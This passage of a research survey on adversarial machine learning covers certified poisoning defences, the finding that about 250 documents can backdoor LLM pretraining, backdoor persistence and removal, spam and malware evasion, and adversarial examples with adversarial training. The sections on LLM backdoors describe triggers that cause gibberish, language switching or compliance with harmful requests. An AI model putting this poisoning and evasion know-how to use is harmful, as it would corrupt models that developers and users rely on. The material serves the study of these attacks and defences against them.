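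A defence that stops a known attack may still fail against a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated an approximate upper bound that covers all attacks, for a defender who removes outliers and then minimises a convex loss. They studied two filters together. The sphere filter discards examples too far from the mean of their class. The slab filter does the same, but measures distance only along the line joining the two class means. F is the set of examples that pass both filters. The attacker adds ηn examples to n clean ones, so η is measured relative to the clean data here.

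The bound rests on three observations:

- With enough data and a suitable regulariser, the loss on new data is close to the average loss on the clean training examples.
- The hinge loss is never negative, so adding the poison's losses to the total can only make it larger.
- The learner chooses the weights that minimise this total, so the total is no larger than it would be for any other weights w. Against fixed weights, the worst poison is many copies of the one example in F with the highest loss.

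Every w therefore gives an upper bound on the damage:

U(w) = average clean loss of w + η · (highest loss of w on any example in F)

To find a small value of U, the algorithm starts with some w, finds the example in F with the highest loss, adjusts w to reduce U, and repeats. The examples it finds form a candidate attack. If training on them produces a loss close to the smallest U, the bound is nearly tight and no attack can do much better. For a convex loss, the gap closes as the number of rounds grows. The bound also assumes that the filter does not remove important clean data.

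| Data set | Clean examples and features | Filter uses | Poison added | Error without poison | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 13,007 and 784 | True class means | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 1,800 and 2,048 | True class means | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 and 89,527 | True class means | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 13,007 and 784 | Means of the poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
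| Dogfish | 1,800 and 2,048 | Means of the poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

In the first two rows, the error under attack is the highest that any of the tested attacks achieved. The bounds guarantee an error of at most 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish. These image classes are far apart, and an example that passes the filter can't move the hyperplane far. The film reviews have tens of thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, and the class means are close together. This leaves the attacker much more room inside F. The bound for the reviews is also much looser, partly because it ignores the constraint that a real review contains each word a whole number of times.

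No defender knows the true class means, so the last two rows are closer to practice. In those rows, the attacker puts nearly all its poison at one point, which pulls the estimated mean of a class towards it and rotates the slab until the poison lies inside. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image data sets as safe with at most 5% poison.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang followed this up with *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which tests attacks designed to evade five kinds of filter. With 3% poison, the attacks raised an SVM's error from 3% to 24% on a collection of Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. One of the filters discards examples that have no close neighbours. The attacks evade it by placing the poison in tight clusters, so that each poisoned example has others nearby. For a two-class SVM, poison at only two distinct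 points can do as much damage as any more spread-out attack. A stronger regulariser can increase the damage, because the learner then can't fit the few poisoned examples without changing its predictions elsewhere.

Given ample data, a learner that minimised mistakes would lose at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy to 3% poison. The SVM lost 21 points on the emails and 17 on the reviews. Both data sets have fewer examples than features, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the hinge loss and how much to the shortage of data.

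### 250 documents in a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. This is supervised learning with the next token as the label, so it needs no human labellers. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone who can publish a web page may therefore be able to contribute training examples.

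Earlier experiments on poisoning this stage assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on 260 billion tokens of text, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more documents as models and data sets grow.

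Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, giving eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 runs in total.

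The backdoor was harmless. It made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. Many behaviours that are more dangerous, such as answering requests that a model should refuse, can be measured only after developers have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse some of them.

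They measured success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 prompts that it had not seen in training, once with the trigger and once without. The attack counted as a success if perplexity was more than 50 points higher with the trigger, a difference at which the text was noticeably degraded.

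With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In all the runs with 500 documents, the backdoor appeared after the models had trained on about the same number of them.

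Larger models learn more from each example, so in the results across sizes, faster learning of the poison might cancel out its dilution by more clean data. The runs with half and double the data are evidence against this, because they change the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same. Souly and colleagues found further evidence against it in a second set of experiments on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and added a backdoor that switches the language from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Poisoned examples were less effective when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before updating its parameters. Souly and colleagues suspect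 that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

The pattern also holds in supervised fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage in which a model learns from example requests and answers. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo. When the backdoor was meant to make the model switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three data set sizes that Souly and colleagues tried. They fitted a formula to these results in which the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the data set's size, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would add about five. They caution that slightly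 different data could produce a different formula.

### Why this is compatible with the older theorems

Kearns and Li's limit concerns average error on ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, the theorem allows an ideal learner to guarantee an error of about 0.00016%, but a model can meet that guarantee and still produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

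After Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, its scores on eight standard tests of language understanding and reasoning all stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which uses the length of the input as the trigger, reports a similar result for fine-tuned classifiers. In one of its tests, on the model Gemma-3-4B, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 91.7% to 91.0%. Its attack needed only 90 poisoned examples to reach an average success rate of 91%.

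Clean data doesn't dilute the poison when the trigger is rare. To make a common newsletter's label uncertain, an adversary needs as many wrong copies as there are right ones, but a rare trigger has no right copies to match. Every training document that contains the trigger is poisoned, however much other text there is. The attacker then has to supply enough examples for the model to learn a new rule, so the attack's success depends on sample size rather than noise rate.

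The number 250 does not follow from this argument, and a more complicated behaviour may well need more examples. The argument also suggests that the fraction would matter again if the trigger were a common phrase, since the model would then learn from ordinary documents what should follow it.

### How ordinary quality depends on the poisoned fraction

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured the quantity that the backdoor experiments leave almost unchanged. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, with and without poison, keeping everything else equal. Their poisoned texts also followed a trigger with gibberish or a change of language, but made up a larger share of the data. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text:

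Δ(η) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The results roughly follow a power law, Δ ≈ C·η^a. The exponent a is not a whole number, and it changes with model size and during training.

Smooth theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2, as an example with a single parameter w shows. Suppose the loss on clean data is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and the loss on poison is (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. Training on a mixture minimises

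(1 − η)·w²/2 + η·(w − 1)²/2

and the minimum is at w = η. The clean loss there is η²/2, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. Poison moves the parameter in proportion to η, but the clean loss is flat at its lowest point and at first rises only with the square of the distance.

Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters if the losses are analytic (locally equal to a power series) and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum. A power series contains only whole powers of η, and the first-power term is zero because the clean loss has no slope at its minimum. Kearns and Li's limit grows in proportion to η itself, but it doesn't contradict this result because they count mistakes, which jump from 0 to 1, and let the adversary choose a different clean distribution for each η.

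A fractional exponent therefore requires something non-smooth. Halder and colleagues propose a combination of heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples with very large values carry part of the signal, and a learner that clips values above a threshold τ. A higher threshold preserves more signal but gives poisoned examples more influence. The threshold that best balances these effects depends on η, and this dependence produces the fractional exponent.

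They work this out in a regression model where a value exceeds u with probability u^(−q). If there is plenty of data for every parameter, clipping causes an error of order τ^(−(q−1)) and poison adds one of order ητ. The two are equal when τ is of order η^(−1/q). At that τ, squaring their sum gives damage of order η^(2−2/q). The exponent is 1 for q = 2 and approaches the smooth value of 2 as q grows and the tail becomes lighter.

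The exponent is different if each parameter receives only a few clean examples, however small η becomes. Those few examples cannot outweigh a poisoned one, so a share of the parameters proportional to η each have a squared error of order τ². The total damage is then of order τ^(−q) + ητ², and the best threshold gives an exponent of q/(q + 2), or 1/2 for q = 2. Reducing the poison 100-fold would reduce the damage 10,000-fold in the smooth theory, 100-fold with heavy tails and ample data, and only 10-fold with heavy tails and scarce data. Simulations of the regression model matched both heavy-tailed exponents.

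The step from this model to language models is more speculative. Language models do not clip their data this way, but Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time has a similar effect, because training quickly fits the directions where the loss curves steeply and leaves the flattest ones unfinished. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found numerical evidence that the degree of flatness has a heavy tail. Their theory then gives an exponent that starts near 1 and, as training continues, falls in small models and rises in larger ones. They present this only as a plausible mechanism, because several of its assumptions remain untested. They also expect the law to change at very small η, so we can't use it to estimate how much ordinary quality a model loses to 250 documents.

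### Whether a backdoor survives until the model is in use

A pretrained model goes through more training before people use it, and clean data can weaken a backdoor even though it does little to prevent one. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the success rate of the German backdoor fell slowly. In one experiment the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more training than the last. The poisoned model had sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but the clean training soon stopped this, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

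Fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more effectively. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and the same treatment almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia.

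Souly and colleagues therefore say that they have not demonstrated an attack that works from start to finish. The earlier studies they cite differ on how well backdoors persist. One found that gibberish backdoors survived later training while backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. Another found that backdoors lasted longer in larger models, but these had been inserted after pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is much simpler than a behaviour such as stealing data, and that the largest model in the study was far smaller than the leading ones. The 250-document result makes an attack on a leading model more plausible, but does not show how many documents a complex behaviour would need.

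Defences that filter the training data must find a few hundred documents among many millions, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows that poisoning can survive data-level defences. Other recent work tries to repair the trained model. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, estimate the direction in which a known trigger shifts the model's internal activity, then edit the weights to suppress that direction while preserving the model's ability to refuse harmful requests. Their method needs no retraining and reduced the success rate of attacks that insert malicious code to 0%.

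It does require the defender to know the trigger, which ordinary tests do not reveal. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) investigates whether training a model to ignore triggers that the defender has planted also makes it forget unknown ones. Some of its experiments use Gaperon, a family of models that already had language-switching backdoors from pretraining.

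## Adversarial examples: how small changes to an input were found to flip a prediction

An attacker who has no access to the training data can still alter the inputs to a trained classifier. Spammers did this in the early 2000s by padding their messages with innocuous words, and the first papers on test-time attacks showed how to do it with little effort. In 2013 researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make neural networks misclassify a photograph.

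### Spam filtering as a game with costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gains 1 point for each correct label, loses 1 for each spam message it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through but loses points for every change to it.

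The filter is naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold, so it is a halfspace. The spammer knows the weights and looks for the changes with the smallest penalty that bring the total below the threshold. This search is NP-hard in general, but rounding the weights makes it quick. If the smallest penalty is more than 20 points, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

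Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

A filter designed to anticipate the spammer did much better. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into that message. It missed 93 spam messages with added words and 164 with synonyms, and it blocked at most one legitimate message. But it relies on the spammer behaving as predicted. The filter is designed to assume that a spammer would disguise obvious spam whenever that was practical, so a careless spammer who sent it undisguised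 would get through.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter take turns adapting, and the filter's results alternated between two levels. Innocent words stopped being useful once spam was full of them, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again. The analysis assumes that the spammer never tampers with the filter's initial training data, so it does not cover poisoning.

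### How many test messages an attacker needs

Real spammers don't know a filter's weights, but they can send test messages to their own account behind the filter and see which arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many of these queries an attacker needs. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. It only has to find the accepted message closest to the spam it wants to send, whereas a PAC learner needs a good copy of the whole classifier.

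If the features are continuous and the filter is a halfspace, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker changes the features of the blocked message, one at a time, into those of the accepted one until the label flips.
2. It adjusts the last feature it changed until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary.
3. It measures how far it has to move each other feature to flip the label, which reveals the relative sizes of the weights.
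4. It changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost.

The number of queries is polynomial, and the cost comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum.

Filters are harder to attack when their features only record whether a word is present. Even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the label is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek nevertheless showed that an attacker can find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with a message the filter accepts and compares it with the spam they want to send. They then repeatedly undo one difference, or replace two differences with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change would do more than the two least effective changes in the current message combined, so the attacker could still replace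 those two with that one.

Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both filters are halfspaces. Using a dictionary of 23,000 English words, the attack changed a median of 23 words to get a spam message past the naive Bayes filter and 10 to get one past the maximum-entropy filter. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, but limiting the dictionary to the 1,000 most common words reduced these to 25,000 and 10,000. The attack never made more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude runs in which the attack failed at its first step, which were 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.

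### Following the gradient

The spam attacks exploited the simple form of a halfspace. In 2013, a year after their poisoning attack on support vector machines, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov joined five other researchers on an attack that also works against curved boundaries. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, start from a malicious input x, which has a positive score g(x), and solve

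minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ ρ

where d is a measure of distance that suits the application. The attacker computes the gradient of g, moves x′ a short step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats this within the limit ρ. It does not stop on reaching the boundary, because a defender could block inputs that only just cross it by shifting the threshold slightly.

They tried this on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. With the detectors set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, 5 to 10 added keywords were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. The gradient of a linear machine's score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword.

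Support vector machines with curved boundaries were somewhat harder to evade, and neural networks with one hidden layer were much harder. A network's score was almost flat far from its boundary, so the attack had no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues solved this by adding a term that pulls x′ towards known harmless files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits them with first showing that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable at test time.

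The attacker did not need to know the classifier either. The attacker could collect 100 files, label them by querying the detector, train a copy on them and attack the copy. This worked only slightly less often than attacking the original.

### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They took an image x with n pixel values between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give that label:

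minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

This problem resembles the spammer's search for the lowest-cost disguise, with Euclidean length in place of cost. It is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. Minimising the first term keeps the change small, and minimising the second pushes the prediction towards the wrong label l. They tried different values of c to find a small change that still produced the wrong label.

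"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes attacks on linear classifiers and small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It also describes attacks on AlexNet, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. The paper reports an adversarial example for every image tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches.

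Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change by √(‖r‖²/n), a kind of average change per pixel. On MNIST, the average size needed to fool a classifier on every image ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. For AlexNet on 64 photographs, it averaged 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Random noise did far less damage. Noise of size 1 made digits almost unreadable to people, but a classifier still got about half right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

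Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the factor by which each layer of AlexNet can enlarge the difference between two inputs. The limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 800,000. The weights alone therefore do not prevent a tiny change from growing enormously through the network, but the limits do not show that such growth happens.

### The same altered image and other networks

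Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples exploit an accident in the training of one particular network. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images in half, then trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They then altered test images so that A misclassified them, and ran all three networks on the altered images.

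| Change to the test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise of size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Smallest change that fools A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly to C, which was trained on different data. They raised its error to only 5.9%, though this was still more than twice its error under random noise. Enlarging the changes raised C's error to 43%, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. A change just large enough to push an image across A's decision boundary often falls short of C's, but it evidently points in a direction that increases the error of both networks.

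Adversarial examples also transfer between different types of model. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, report that inputs designed to fool deep networks can also fool kernel methods, and suggest that different algorithms learn similar decision boundaries. An attacker may therefore be able to design inputs that fool a model by working on a home-made copy of it.

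Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They suggested that these might resemble the rational numbers, which a random draw from the real line almost never hits, although there is one arbitrarily close to every point. A classifier that is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one would have no measurable error, but an adversary could make it fail by changing the input very slightly. The analogy does not explain why training would produce such a classifier.

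### The linear explanation and a one-step attack

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear function adds up contributions from all its inputs, so many tiny changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train.

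If a network is nearly linear around an image, a single gradient is enough to attack it. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount ρ, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x′ = x + ρ · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

A network computes this gradient in one backward pass, the operation it already uses in training, whereas the earlier method needed a long search for each image.

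| Classifier | Images | ρ | Error on altered images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3 or 7 | 0.25 | 99% | Not given |
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Logistic regression had an error of 1.6% on the original digits. A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because almost every pixel is either ink or background. The method also changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, on a photograph without changing any pixel by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

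Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence for the linear explanation is that such a crude attack works. They also found that adversarial examples fill broad regions. When they moved an image along the gradient-sign direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are scattered points, like the rational numbers.

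The explanation also accounts for transfer. If all networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier, changing an input in a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the others. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network and tested two simpler models on them. On digits that both it and the maxout network misclassified, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to stored patterns, the figure was 54.3%. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial examples made to fool it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

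Two other defenses did poorly. A group of twelve networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group, and a model trained to describe the digits as well as label them had an error rate of 97.5%.

### What the margin means for each kind of attack

The arithmetic is exact for a halfspace. The gradient-sign method moves every coordinate by ρ against the sign of its weight, so the score measured against the true label y falls by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights:

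y(w·x′ − b) = y(w·x − b) − ρ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

No other change of at most ρ per coordinate lowers the score further. Suppose w has length 1 and n weights of equal size, 1/√n, so that their absolute values add up to √n. A colour photograph with 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, so the sum is about 388. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, can shift the score by about 1.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only about 0.004.

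The Euclidean length of this change is √n/255, which is also about 1.5, so the change is no longer tiny by this measure. As with the spam filter, the shortest change that flips the label moves the input straight toward the hyperplane and has length |w·x − b|. For a target with margin γ, therefore, no change shorter than γ can flip the label, however large n is.

The two measures can be compared once every pixel value is divided by √n, which gives inputs a length of at most 1, as the theorems on poisoning require. Changing each original pixel by at most ρ then moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most ρ, so with a margin of 0.01, no change of less than 1% of the brightness range per pixel can flip the target's label. Szegedy and colleagues measured the same distance on the same scale, so their photographs lay on average at most 0.0065 from a point that AlexNet misclassified.

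For poisoning, the margin determines how much evidence each clean example provides against a corrupted one, which is why Servedio's tolerable noise rate includes the factor γ. A wide margin between the data and the target hyperplane therefore helps against both attacks, for different reasons.

The learner's halfspace may lie much closer to the data than the target halfspace does. Servedio's 2003 algorithm limits this by keeping nearly all training examples at least about γ/8 from its hyperplane, so a smaller change to one of those examples cannot flip its predicted label. Long and Servedio's 2011 vote among random halfspaces has no comparable guarantee.

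### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that scores for unaltered images also grow with the number of pixels. If a larger image has proportionally larger scores, the attack gains nothing from the extra pixels. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel.

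This shows that high dimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. But enlarging a digit copies the useful signal into every new pixel, which may not happen with other data. Suppose that 100 informative pixels have weights of 0.07 each, and that 10,000 uninformative ones have weights of 0.007 each because of chance patterns in the training sample. The uninformative pixels contribute nothing systematic to normal scores, but they contribute ten times as much to the attack's effect as the informative ones.

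Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In every image the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine learns to ignore the left half, and crossing its decision boundary requires turning the whole right half grey. This contradicts the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. It is compatible with their weaker statement that a linear model "can have" them if it has enough inputs.

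The third objection is that the changes look different from one model to another. Those that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet look like faint noise. Tanay and Griffin therefore doubted that the two kinds of change had the same cause.

One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that the classifier's decision boundary tilts. Images hardly vary in some directions, for example in corner pixels that are almost always black. A classifier can put large weights on these directions without changing its predictions on normal images, but its boundary then runs close to the data. In one example, the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the predicted labels of only 0.2% of the points, but leaves a typical point at about a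 sixth of its former distance from the boundary.

Corrupted training data can cause this tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white task with pure noise. No adversary chose which images to corrupt. A regularised linear support vector machine tilted by about 3° and remained hard to fool. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, tilted by about 87°, and changed its answers after faint, noise-like changes to the input. Linear classifiers can therefore have the same type of adversarial example as deep networks.

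A classifier can have a tilted boundary and still do well on ordinary tests. After one standard rescaling of the pixels, a support vector machine misclassified only 1.5% of normal digits, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to cause a misclassification. Tanay and Griffin suspected that adversarial examples for deep networks also result from overfitting, and conceded that nobody knew how to regularise such networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images, works by removing the tilt.

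This account does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued that overfitting cannot easily explain why networks trained on different images make the same mistakes, since each network would fit different accidents of its training images. Adversarial examples caused by tilting could still transfer if the boundaries of different networks tilt in the same directions, which they might, because the directions in which images hardly vary are a property of the data.

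*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the paper counted the linear pieces along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The count was high, and gradient-sign directions tended to cross more pieces than random ones. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity around an image, but it is weaker evidence against approximate linearity, because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope. Later explanations are based on the geometry of high-dimensional distributions, or on faint patterns in the data that do predict the label.

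### Whether this work grew out of research on malicious noise

Research on adversarial examples came after the theory of malicious noise but did not grow out of it. Neither Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper, which has 13 references, nor Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 paper cites any work on malicious noise, spam filtering or evasion. The researchers may still have known of that work, but their question clearly came from elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues compare their method with hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique that retrains a model on examples it gets wrong.

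The security researchers did not build on the theory of malicious noise either. Dalvi and colleagues cite only one work by Kearns, a tutorial on game theory. Lowd and Meek cite Valiant's 1984 paper on PAC learning, but only to contrast it with their own model. Biggio and colleagues cite Dalvi and colleagues, Lowd and Meek, and several poisoning experiments, including their own, but not Kearns and Li. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that work on deep networks rediscovered phenomena that security researchers already knew. They date the beginning of adversarial machine learning to 2004, which is 19 years after Valiant introduced malicious noise.

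*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the discoveries by Biggio's and Szegedy's groups as concurrent. Biggio's paper came out first, in 2013, but Goodfellow's earliest written record of Szegedy's finding is an email from 2012.

The separation affected how researchers defined the problem. A spammer has a reason to limit changes to a message, since it must still advertise something. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, argues that most work on defending against small perturbations never identified an attacker with a comparable reason. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for example, can evade a copyright detector by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because the viewers do not mind.

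## Adversarial training and the defences that failed

Adversarial training protects a network against adversarial examples by generating them during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. It is still the basis of the strongest measured defences in late 2026. Many other early defences failed once other researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

### Training on the worst perturbation

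Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ that change no pixel by more than ρ ]

Here δ is the change to the image, and J is again the loss of a network with weights θ. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change to an image for the current weights. The outer minimisation is the search for weights at which even that change does little harm. Ordinary training is the case ρ = 0.

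The fast gradient sign method makes a single attempt at the inner problem. That is enough for a halfspace, but a network's loss can curve within the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues found that for large ρ, networks trained on one-step examples overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to stronger attacks. They therefore used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and ρ = 8, one training step goes like this:

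1. The algorithm takes a batch of images and shifts every pixel by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It moves any pixel that is now more than 8 from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken seven steps, keeping the weights fixed throughout.
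5. It updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels.

A pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 97. If the gradient always points upwards, the pixel moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, then to 108, where it stays.

Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and step 4 has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but in the experiments the loss on altered images still fell steadily.

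A greater risk is that PGD gets stuck at a harmless change and misses a much worse one nearby. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks will seldom do much better than PGD. The test can't rule out an isolated, far more damaging change that can't be found by following gradients.

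| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy on MNIST, ρ = 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ρ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

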